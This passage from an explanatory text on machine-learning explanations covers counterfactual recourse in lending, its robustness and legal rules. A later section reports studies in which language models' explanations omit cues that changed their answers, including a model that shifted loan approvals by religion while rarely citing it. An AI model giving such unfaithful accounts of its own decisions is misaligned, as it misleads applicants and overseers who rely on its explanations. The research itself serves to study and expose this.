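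The "miss" term falls to zero once the score is safely past the threshold. A squared penalty with a target of 1 would instead favour making both changes, which scores 0.9, even though either change alone is enough. DiCE handles sparsity later, by modifying the counterfactuals it has found. Users can also hold a feature fixed or limit its range.

A counterfactual may still describe someone who could hardly exist. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of advice to obtain a higher degree and become younger. *FACE* (2019) avoids such advice by using only real cases. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) describes the method as linking the training cases into a graph, removing links to infeasible counterfactuals, and finding the shortest path to a case with the desired outcome. Path lengths depend on how common cases are along the way. The software's memory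 use grows with the square of the number of cases, so users may have to work with a sample.

A plausible situation may still be out of reach for a particular person. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features they can act on. Nobody can reduce their age, and people can gain a doctorate but not lose one. For linear classifiers, the researchers solve

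minimise cost(a) subject to f(x + a) = approve, with a among the feasible actions

They express this as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve while proving that the solution is the best possible. The software returns either the easiest feasible action or proof that none exists.

The single neuron with weights of 2, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 2 makes the same decisions as the lender, so this method applies to it. The refused applicant has a total of 1 and can get the missing point by gaining savings or clearing the debt. Someone on a low income can reach at most 1, with savings and no debt, so they have no recourse if they can't raise their income.

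Excluding features that people can't change can hide bias, however. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that explanations focused on easy changes may conceal a decision that depended largely on race. In the law-school example, barring changes to race would have given the student more practical advice but hidden the evidence of bias. An auditor therefore needs a search that includes features people can't change.

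### What the explanation leaves unsaid

A counterfactual describes the model's behaviour exactly, but someone has to decide what "nearby" means. Barocas and colleagues point out that $5,000 of income might be equivalent to one year in a job in one lender's data, and $10,000 in a competitor's. The two lenders could then advise the same person differently. Neither figure measures how much money, time or effort the change would take for that person. The refused applicant may find it easy to clear a small debt and impossible to clear a large one, but the loan model records both as D = 1.

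The lender also decides which counterfactual to show. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could pick one that leads to a high-interest loan. The applicant might never learn that a different change would have secured a lower rate. Showing more counterfactuals reduces this power but reveals more of the model. To tailor the advice instead, the lender would need information about the applicant's health, family or plans, which many people would not want a lender to have.

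Changing an input also differs from causing that change in the world, as when someone uses up their savings to repay a debt. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a lender that approves a loan if

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

Suppose a model approves applicants whose salary plus five times their balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches $200,000. A counterfactual explanation that holds the balance fixed gives a required salary of $100,000, which is a raise of $25,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 is enough, because it would also increase the balance to $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

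Advice can also fail because following it changes other features the model uses. Barocas and colleagues consider a model that uses income and length of employment. If an explanation mentions only income, someone may change jobs to earn more, which resets their length of employment, and still be refused.

Karimi and colleagues show that making only the changes listed in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce the desired prediction only if the changed features don't affect any others. They propose searching for the set of actions that takes the least effort, using a causal model to work out all the consequences. Wachter and colleagues chose not to use a causal model, partly because an accurate one is hard to build and to explain to the public.

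They also had in mind checking the data for errors, which doesn't need one. If the lender has recorded a debt that the applicant has already repaid, then "you would have been approved without the debt" is what the applicant needs to know. Correcting the record changes only that input.

Advice can also get a loan approved without achieving what the lender intended. The refused applicant could borrow more money and leave it in a savings account. The model already records a debt, so the score would rise to 0.7 and the lender would approve the loan, although the applicant would be no better able to repay it.

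### Three assumptions that readers make

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years, but this plan relies on assumptions about the model that go beyond the explanation.

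One assumption is *monotonicity*, which means that more of the suggested change also works. Formally, if the score f(x) is at or above the threshold t, increasing the feature further never takes it below t. The loan model is monotonic in income and savings. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, may not be, because its boundary can be jagged and leave pockets of approval surrounded by refusals. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with someone who works more hours than the counterfactual suggests and ends up back in the refused region. Barocas and colleagues imagine a credit model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waited too long would miss the range.

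She also assumes *stability of the counterfactual*, meaning that the advice still holds if her other features change slightly. For this to be true, every feature must have a range of values around the counterfactual within which the model approves everyone. She will be 34 when she reapplies, so the range for age must include 34. If the model's decision boundary is complex, the approved region around the counterfactual may be so narrow that ageing two years takes her out of it. Günther and colleagues found a real example in a decision tree trained on German credit data, where the advice to build up savings of 100 marks was valid only as long as the applicant didn't also open a checking account.

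*Stability around the input* means that similar people get similar advice. There must be a range of values around the original case x₀ in which the model refuses everyone and the same change gets everyone approved:

f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀))

Here x_C is the counterfactual. Even the loan model can violate this. Someone with a low income who otherwise matches the refused applicant would score only 0.1 after gaining savings and 0.2 after clearing the debt, so neither piece of advice would work. People with high and low incomes arguably aren't similar, but in a model with a jagged boundary, a few dollars of income could make the same difference.

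An applicant can't check any of these assumptions from the counterfactual, because it gives the model's decision at only one other point. Günther and colleagues want lenders to state the ranges alongside the advice.

### Advice that must survive a new model

If the lender later raises the threshold from 0.45 to 0.55, an applicant who followed the advice to clear the debt is refused again, because their score is still 0.5. The savings advice still works because its score of 0.7 leaves a wide margin. A search for the smallest change tends to produce narrow margins, since going further past the boundary requires a larger change.

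Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain credit models, and an applicant may need months to make the changes a counterfactual recommends. They report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues to treat the counterfactual as a promise, so that the lender would have to approve anyone who made those changes, even if the model had changed in the meantime. This would protect the applicant, but the lender would have to make some loans that are bad risks according to its new model.

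The alternative is to find advice that works for many models. Of the three one-rule lists that matched the lender's decisions equally well, one requires savings and another requires no debt. To satisfy all three, the applicant would have to make two changes instead of one.

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, developed a method that searches for such advice without listing the models. For a linear model with best-fitting weights θ, they approximate the set of nearly-as-good weights by an ellipsoid around θ. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to an input x is then

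θᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x)

where ε is how much worse than the best model the others may fit the data, and H measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. ElliCE finds the nearest input for which this lowest score still reaches the threshold. In a neural network, it lets only the last layer's weights vary.

The researchers compared ElliCE with other methods designed for robustness. They counted a counterfactual as robust if every model in a test group accepted it. One group contained networks retrained with new random seeds, and another contained networks with slightly perturbed weights. All had a training loss close to the original's. These are the results for a diabetes dataset, with distances in standardised units:

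| Method | Robust to retraining | Distance | Robust to perturbed weights | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElliCE | 98% | 2.15 | 98% | 3.22 |
| T:Rex | 94% | 2.47 | 94% | 4.18 |
| ROAR | 86% | 1.86 | 31% | 1.86 |
| PROPLACE | 48% | 2.01 | 8% | 2.01 |

The changes recommended by ROAR and PROPLACE were smaller but failed much more often. On a FICO lending dataset, 83% of T:Rex's counterfactuals remained valid after retraining, but none did after the weights were perturbed. All of ElliCE's remained valid in both tests, but the average distance rose from 3.53 to 5.06. Turbal and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for linear models, because a larger ε always requires a larger change. They also tuned each method for robustness beforehand, so results could be worse after an unanticipated kind of model change.

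Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured the cost differently, by giving each person a fixed budget for change. The method, ORPM, needs a list of models, which can be of different types. It works like a repeated game in which, each round, one player picks a change within the budget that does well against a weighted mix of the models. The other player then shifts weight towards the models that are hardest to satisfy.

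With 24 linear models, German credit data and a budget of 2 standardised units, the results were as follows:

| Requirement | Success |
|---|---|
| An affordable change satisfies one model (average over the 24) | 92.5% |
| Every model has an affordable change, possibly a different one each time | 64.4% |
| One affordable change satisfies all 24 models | 57.2% |
| ORPM finds such a change | 57.1% |

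ORPM therefore found nearly all the solutions that existed. Most of the drop from 92.5% came from people who had no recourse within the budget under at least one model. With a budget of 5, ORPM succeeded for 99.7% of people, but this helps only those who can make changes that large.

Advice that satisfies a known list of models may not satisfy new ones. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, ORPM's advice satisfied all 24 linear models for everyone tested, but there was nobody for whom it satisfied all of another 50 models. ElliCE's advice satisfied all 50 for 99% of people. On the German data with a budget of 5, ORPM did better, with 99% against ElliCE's 27%. Another method searched for the shortest change that would satisfy all of 12 neural networks, but at most 2% of its advice satisfied all of 50 new networks, probably because the shortest such change ends on the boundary of at least one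 network.

The burden can also differ between groups. With linear models and a budget of 5 on the Give Me Some Credit data, the success rates of people under 40 and people aged 40 or over differed by 36.7 percentage points. Raising the budget to 10 reduced this gap to 19.6 points. On the COMPAS data, however, raising the budget from 1 to 2 widened the gap between women and men from 7.0 to 16.5 points. Jabbari cautions that many of the confidence intervals are wide.

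### Advice based on incomplete data

Advice can also fail because the lender's information is incomplete. Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, illustrate this with a model that approves if x + y ≥ 4. A person has x = 1 and y = 1, but x is missing and the software fills in 2. Adding 1 to y seems sufficient, since 2 + 2 = 4, but the person's true total would be 1 + 2 = 3, which is still below the threshold.

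One study tested ten recourse methods on neural networks for four datasets. The researchers deleted one to three values per case, filled them in with standard techniques, and applied the resulting advice to the original case. *Recourse validity* is the share of cases in which the advice worked. With one missing value, the median was 0.856 for methods designed to be robust to changes in the model and 0.713 for the others. With three missing values, it was 0.703 and 0.589. This robustness therefore gives some protection against missing data, although the robust methods still often failed.

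The robust methods all required larger changes than a method that only minimises distance. ARMIN, which is not one of the robust methods, searches for advice that works for several possible values of the missing data. It was about as reliable as the robust methods but produced the least plausible counterfactuals.

None of the four datasets was about lending. Leofante and colleagues point out that a counterfactual may make no sense for an incomplete loan application, because the lender can't yet make a decision. The figures are more relevant to cases such as a power plant with a faulty sensor, where the operator still needs to know what to adjust.

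### What the law requires for a single decision

A law can require a decision-maker to give reasons (the facts that affected the decision), the logic (how the procedure used those facts) or recourse (a way to obtain a better decision). The main European and American rules differ on reasons and logic, and none requires recourse.

| Rule | Reasons | Logic | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Which personal data the procedure used | Yes | No |
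| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | A right to contest some decisions, but no advice on how to get approval |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The main elements of the decision | Only the AI system's role | No |
| US adverse-action notices | The specific principal reasons | No | No |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but recitals aren't binding. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions and about their significance and likely consequences.

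In 2017, Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice has since interpreted Article 15 more broadly. In C-203/22, the case of the Austrian phone customer, it required a description of the procedure actually applied and added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the court suggested it as a way to make the logic intelligible and did not create a duty to advise people on how to succeed. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

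Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant adverse effect on the person. It need not be fully automated, so the right could help an applicant whose loan officer relied on a score. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

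Article 86's practical status in December 2026 is unclear. Under the 2024 text of the Act, it was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Günther and colleagues report that, after a 2026 amendment, the main requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, Articles 8 to 15, apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 isn't one of those articles, but it depends on the same high-risk category, so an applicant who relied on it before December 2027 might face a dispute over whether the lender's system already counts as high-risk.

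In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give principal reasons, which they do in an adverse-action notice. Lenders cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Barocas and colleagues quote the rule that a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. They also point out that the official interpretation suggests two comparisons, both with averages rather than with the decision boundary.

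One of those comparisons is between the refused applicant and people who only just passed. In the loan table, these people score 0.5 and have a high income, no savings and no debt. The applicant differs from them only in having a debt, so the notice would list the debt and omit savings. The other comparison is with all applicants. If the lender measured it with the Shapley values calculated earlier, the notice would list the lack of savings first, then the debt. The applicant would not learn from either notice that fixing just one of the two problems would have been enough.

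Barocas and colleagues still see a purpose in this kind of notice. Principal reasons justify a decision by identifying what counted against the applicant, including factors the applicant can't change. Someone who suspects discrimination may find that more useful than advice on how to get approved next time.

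## Language models explaining their own answers

A lender that used a language model to assess applications could ask the model for the reasons for a refusal. The reply would be a self-explanation, which is a local explanation because it concerns one answer but is, unusually, written by the model being explained. LIME and gradient methods compute their results from the model itself, so those results have a fixed connection to the model even when people misread them. A self-explanation is more text from the model, and nothing in how the model produces it ensures that it reflects the computation behind the answer.

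Ordinary training doesn't teach a language model to connect its explanations to what actually drives its decisions. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that pre-training rewards knowledge of the outside world, and that the usual later training stages never reward a model for predicting how it would behave in another conversation. A model can therefore learn good reasons for refusing a loan from human writing without learning which ones affect its own decisions.

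### Reasons, reasoning and edited inputs

A language model can explain its own answer in three ways. It can give a reason after the answer, which is too late to have affected it. It can write out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before the answer. This reasoning can affect the answer because the model uses it as input when producing the answer. The model can also write an edited version of the original input that would supposedly have changed its answer. This is a counterfactual explanation written by the model instead of found by a search algorithm.

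A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still misrepresent how the model reached it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, separate causal faithfulness (whether the answer depends on the written reasoning) from explanatory faithfulness (whether the text reflects how the model reached its decision). *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examines the gap between the two by planting a reason in a model's reasoning. In one example, the planted reason for leaving Einstein out of the answer is that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. As the title indicates, such text influences the answer, but the models' later explanations don't mention this influence.

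### Predicting the model's other answers

If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer and explanation.
2. Pick a similar question from the same dataset, differing in at most two features.
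3. Show a second model, the predictor, the first question and its answer, and have it predict the answer to the similar question.
4. Have the predictor try again with the explanation.
5. Ask the original model the similar question and score both predictions.

The result is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove:

Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

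Suppose a language model makes the same eight decisions as the lender. Six kinds of applicant differ from the refused applicant in one or two features, and three of them get loans. A predictor that knows only about the refusal and always guesses "deny" is right about three of the six. If the model's explanation for the refusal is "a debt and no savings", the predictor will expect it to approve anyone with savings or without a debt. These predictions are right for four of the six and wrong for two kinds of low-income applicant, so the gain is (4/6 − 3/6) / (1 − 3/6), or one third. An explanation that gave the full rule would have a gain of 1.

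The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The gain, averaged over five predictors, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82%.

The gain also depends on the predictor. The explanations removed about 23% of errors for the two strongest predictors and about 34% for the other three. Without an explanation, all five too often predicted that the answer would change when it didn't, and the explanations reduced this bias.

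The gain varied even more by subject, averaging 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where explanations from one model, Gemma 3 12B, made predictions clearly worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. With about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, though some of the predictors might have been wrong without them.

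A positive gain doesn't show that an explanation draws on the model's own computation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The substitutes produced gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations. A model with no access to the one being explained therefore provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

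The researchers attribute the remaining 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points to privileged self-knowledge. The difference is consistent across all five model families, but general associations may be a simpler explanation. A model that associates education with high incomes will probably use education in its answers and mention it in its explanations, even if it has no access to how it reached any particular answer.

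Even a gain of 1 would not show which procedure the model used, because different procedures can give the same outputs, as the lender's formula and the full loan rule do. But a test that uses only outputs can show that an explanation leads to wrong predictions, which is enough to reject it as a guide to the model's behaviour.

### Testing a model's own edits

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had a model classify a text, asked it to make the smallest edit that would change its own answer, and then had it classify the edited text. They call the share of edits that change the answer *faithfulness*, although it measures only the model's behaviour.

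They asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion weights, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative and whether one sentence followed from another. This measure rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The smallest Llama model changed its own answer on 4% of film reviews, and the largest on 89%.

A model may be able to pass this test with little self-knowledge, because replacing "dull" and "predictable" with "engaging" and "enjoyable" would change the answer of almost any competent classifier. The prompt can also make an edit more convincing without making it more accurate. When the researchers had models first list the words their answers were based on, the edits overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked as important, but in many cases they changed the answer less often.

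A model can also pass by changing far more than necessary. For the refused applicant, "gain savings and clear the debt" would lead to approval, but either change would be enough. To measure this excess, Mayne and colleagues (2025) used small datasets about incomes, house prices and heart disease. They ran each model on every possible combination of features to find the nearest input that would change its answer.

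When researchers asked OpenAI's o3 for a counterfactual, an edited input that would change its answer, its edits always changed the answer but went too far by 16% to 50% of the greatest possible distance, depending on the dataset. Asked for a house it would value at over $1.5 million, o3 often described the largest one available. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient edit, most edits were too small to change the answer. On the income data, the seven models' average success rate fell from 97% to 36%.

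o3 could always identify the closest of four alternatives by the required measure of distance, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain its failures. Randomness doesn't explain most of Llama 3.3 70B's failures, since 91.4% of its failed edits failed under all 50 of the researchers' rewordings of the income question. In 30 samples of another model's reasoning, the researchers found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if it were explaining a different model. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

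### Whether larger models explain themselves better

The prediction study found no clear trend with size among proprietary models, which seems to conflict with the figure of 12 points per doubling. Most of the conflict disappears when the results are arranged by size. For the edits, the table shows the average over three prompting methods on film reviews.

| Billions of weights | Qwen 2.5: edits that changed the answer | Qwen 3: prediction gain |
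|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | – | 11% |
| 1.5–1.7 | 12% | 16% |
| 3–4 | 26% | 24% |
| 7–8 | 74% | 29% |
| 14 | 80% | 34% |
| 32 | 89% | 36% |
| 72 | 87% | – |

Both measures rise quickly with model size among small models and level off among larger ones. Kalyvas and colleagues fitted a single slope to the whole range, so their 12-point figure averages steep early gains with small or absent later ones. It is a poor guide to proprietary models, which may all be past the size range where gains are steep. On the sentence pairs, however, the Llama models kept improving up to 70 billion weights, so the size at which gains level off depends on the task.

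The tests also measure different abilities. Writing an edit that changes an answer requires skill at the task and at following instructions, which small models often lack. In the prediction test, the predictor already has the model's answer and may share its general knowledge, so an explanation is scored only on the information it adds. Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain of the 18 models, which included its 12- and 27-billion-weight versions and several proprietary models.

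### Influences that go unmentioned

Evidence against self-explanations comes mainly from tests that add a cue to a question and look at the cases where it changes the answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach for chains of thought in 2023, finding that cues such as a suggested answer shifted models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration for modern language models. The problem persisted in reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential cues 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% in a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues.

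Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with added cues that pointed to a wrong answer, and counted only cases where the model switched to that answer. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model, and this rate was not strongly related to model size. Acknowledgement was most common (79.4%) when the cue was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, and least common (35.5%) when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer.

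These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. For a cue about a professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9% according to one automated judge and 97.3% under a procedure that accepted matching keywords. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in 2025. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader criterion and possible changes to the model. The figures are therefore better for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often models hide an influence.

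Keywords related to the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. But the prompt asked them only to select an answer, so many may have had no reason to mention the cue again. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the cue. Short explanations can still be more useful than reasoning for some purposes. In the prediction study, the Qwen 3 models' short explanations led to larger gains than their reasoning, which was more than five times as long.

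*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A hint could prompt a model to consider an option that it then accepts for the reasons it gives, so its explanation would be incomplete but not false. However, the omission could be what matters most to an applicant who wants to know whether a protected characteristic affected the decision. Tests that use planted hints are also limited because newer models follow the hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine.

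Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences on more realistic decisions, testing seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They had one language model propose details that might affect a decision, then created pairs of applications that differed in one detail. They flagged a detail if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

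In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Some individual decisions may have changed by chance, in which case an explanation that leaves out religion would be accurate. The shift across 2,500 applications is much harder to attribute to chance, though Arcuschin and colleagues caution that an edit can change more than the intended detail.

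The same problem appears in explanations that models write after answering. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six frontier models guess authors' ages, then told them the correct ages and asked them to explain their reasoning. The model that described the bias in its judgments most fluently was also the most affected by it. An admission of bias can therefore sound perceptive without being evidence of better judgment.

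### Training models to explain themselves

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained models on explanations built from the models' own behaviour. For each text, they hid one word at a time and found the word whose absence most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. They then trained the model to name that word, to hide it, or to replace it so that the answer would change.

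The table shows how often the edit implied by the explanation changed how the 13-billion-weight model classified the sentiment of social media posts.

| Explanation style | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Hide the word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replace the word | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training on correct classifications instead brought no such improvement. The gains also carried over to styles that a model had not practised. For example, learning to name influential words made it better at hiding or replacing them. Gains carried over reliably to new tasks and to explanations of several words only when the model had learned to name words. The models were old and small, and most explanations still failed in two of the three styles. The test also resembles the method that generated the training examples, so the models may have learned to imitate a simple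 attribution method rather than report their reasoning.

Cheah and colleagues directly trained models to disclose what influenced their answers. They inserted a word or an opinion into a question and rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out otherwise. They measured the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation, which is zero for a model that mentions everything or nothing. For inserted words, the correlation reached 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. Part of this gain may be spurious, because the researchers identified the influential insertions before training and the models' decisions could have changed since.

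In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained models to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer, and the models became fairly good at it. But when asked to explain their answers, the models still failed to mention those insertions and often wrote that the inserted word had no effect.

Rewarding disclosure improved explanations on new datasets but helped little with new kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama became slightly better at disclosing the effect of opinions (a correlation of 0.18), but Qwen did not. Training on opinions did not help either model disclose the effect of inserted words. A lender that trained its model to disclose one kind of influence would still have to test whether it disclosed the others.

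## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

The refused loan applicant, who has a high income, no savings and a debt, has a score of 0.3. This table compares the explanations of this result that several methods produced in the earlier sections.

| Method | High income | No savings | Debt | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, σ = 0.5 | +0.31 | −0.39 | −0.20 | How does the score respond to small departures from this application? |
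| LIME, σ = 2 | +0.43 | −0.27 | −0.20 | How does it respond across a wide range of applicants? |
| SHAP, all eight kinds of applicant as reference | +0.19 | −0.16 | −0.10 | Why 0.3 rather than the average, 0.375? |
| SHAP, reference with high income, savings, no debt | 0 | −0.40 | −0.20 | Why 0.3 rather than 0.9? |
| Integrated gradients, reference with low income, no savings, no debt | +0.30 | 0 | −0.20 | Why 0.3 rather than 0.2? |
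| Integrated gradients, reference with low income, savings, no debt | +0.45 | −0.25 | −0.20 | How do the differences from another applicant with 0.3 cancel out? |
| Sufficient rule | not needed | needed | needed | Which facts guarantee a refusal? |
| Counterfactual 1 | – | gain savings | – | What single change would bring approval? |
| Counterfactual 2 | – | – | clear the debt | What other single change would? |

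Every row is correct. The values in each SHAP and integrated gradients row add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score, apart from rounding. The LIME rows are the best linear fits for their kernel widths. The lender refuses everyone who has a debt and no savings. The two changed applications score 0.7 and 0.5, both above the threshold of 0.45.

Even so, income has the largest attribution in four of the six rows and the lack of savings has the largest in the other two, and each has an attribution of exactly zero in one row. Someone who saw only one row could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Which row is faithful depends on the question being asked, and each standard test of faithfulness is based on a particular question that is left unstated.

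### Removing and adding features

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. An insertion test starts with no features and adds the highest-ranked ones first. In both tests, the output should change quickly if the ranking is good. A third measure, *sufficiency*, keeps only the top features and checks how close the output stays to the original.

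As with SHAP, someone has to decide what replaces a missing feature. If the tester averages over the eight kinds of applicant, the scores change as follows:

| Feature | Removed from the full application | Added to an empty one |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.3 → 0.15 | 0.375 → 0.6 |
| No savings | 0.3 → 0.5 | 0.375 → 0.25 |
| Debt | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.375 → 0.275 |

If changes in either direction count, an explanation should rank savings first according to the deletion test, because removing savings moves the score most. It should rank income first according to the insertion test. According to the sufficiency test, it should rank debt first, because debt alone gives a score of 0.275, the closest of the three to 0.3. The three tests therefore disagree about which feature should come first, even though the model, applicant and method of filling gaps are the same.

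The results also depend on which values the tester substitutes for the removed features. If removing a feature means setting it to 0, removing income changes the score by 0.3, removing debt changes it by 0.2, and removing savings does nothing, since savings are already 0. These changes equal the sizes of the integrated gradients attributions from the all-zero reference. The test therefore favors explanations that use the substituted values as their reference.

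The best-known flaw is that removing features can produce unrealistic inputs. A photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so a network's score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the hidden patch mattered.

*Infidelity* is the average squared error when attributions are used to predict how altering the input changes the output. If the tester changes one loan feature at a time, the error is almost zero for narrow LIME and about 0.01 for wide LIME. If all eight combinations are equally likely, the order reverses, to about 0.02 for narrow LIME and 0.01 for wide LIME. Sarpong and Commey explain that, for any choice of alterations, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares fit to those alterations, so the choice largely determines which method scores better.

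### Retraining, planted features and stability scores

ROAR (remove and retrain) is meant to solve the problem of strange inputs. The tester masks the top-ranked features throughout the data, trains a new model on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained with random features masked. If the ranking is good, masking its top features should lower accuracy more than masking random ones. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, but it takes a lot of compute because every measurement requires training a model.

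A bigger problem is that the new model may rely on different features from the model that needs explaining. In the earlier example where home ownership matched savings exactly, a model trained without the savings column could use home ownership instead and lose no accuracy, even if the original relied entirely on savings. Accuracy is also an average over many cases. In the loan table, the best possible accuracy is 62.5% if the income column is removed and 87.5% if either one of the other two is removed instead. Income is the most useful feature overall, but this applicant would also have been refused with a low income.

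Testers can also create a case where they know which feature the model relies on. For text, they insert a marker word into the training examples of one class, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether explanations rank the word near the top. This is good evidence about strong, simple shortcuts but weaker evidence about anything subtler, such as an interaction between two features. Comparing explanations with human annotations, such as a box drawn around the object in a photograph, gives even weaker evidence. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate explanation should highlight the water and will not match the box around the boat.

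Stability scores measure how much an explanation moves when something minor changes. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define an index

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

where Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and those produced after small changes. The changes include noise in the input, duplicated features, retraining and gradual shifts in the data. A score of 1 means that the explanation didn't move at all.

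The duplicate savings column from the section on Shapley values illustrates the index. Under the conditional value function, adding the copy changed income's attribution by 0.0125 and the original savings column's by 0.0875. These differences add up to 0.1, so the index is 1/1.1, or 0.91. If the lender expressed scores in percentage points, the same differences would add up to 10 and the index would be 0.09. Index values are therefore comparable only between explanations on the same scale.

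Sengupta and colleagues tested explanation methods on brain recordings, human movement data, Norwegian electricity demand and small photographs. They report that methods based on gradients and Shapley values were often unstable, while measures of statistical dependence, such as mutual information, were consistently more stable. But they describe mutual information as a reference point that doesn't produce local explanations. It gives every case the same numbers, so noise in one case can't change them. A method that gave "income" as the explanation for every prediction would also get a perfect stability score, whether or not the model used income.

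Randomization tests, covered in the section on gradients, have a similar limit, since passing them shows only that an explanation depends on the model in some way. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures and reporting where they conflict, because earlier research found that the method ranked best by one measure is often ranked worst by another.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explained models at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought the sizes of attributions from different methods weren't comparable, and looked instead at the top features, their order and their signs.

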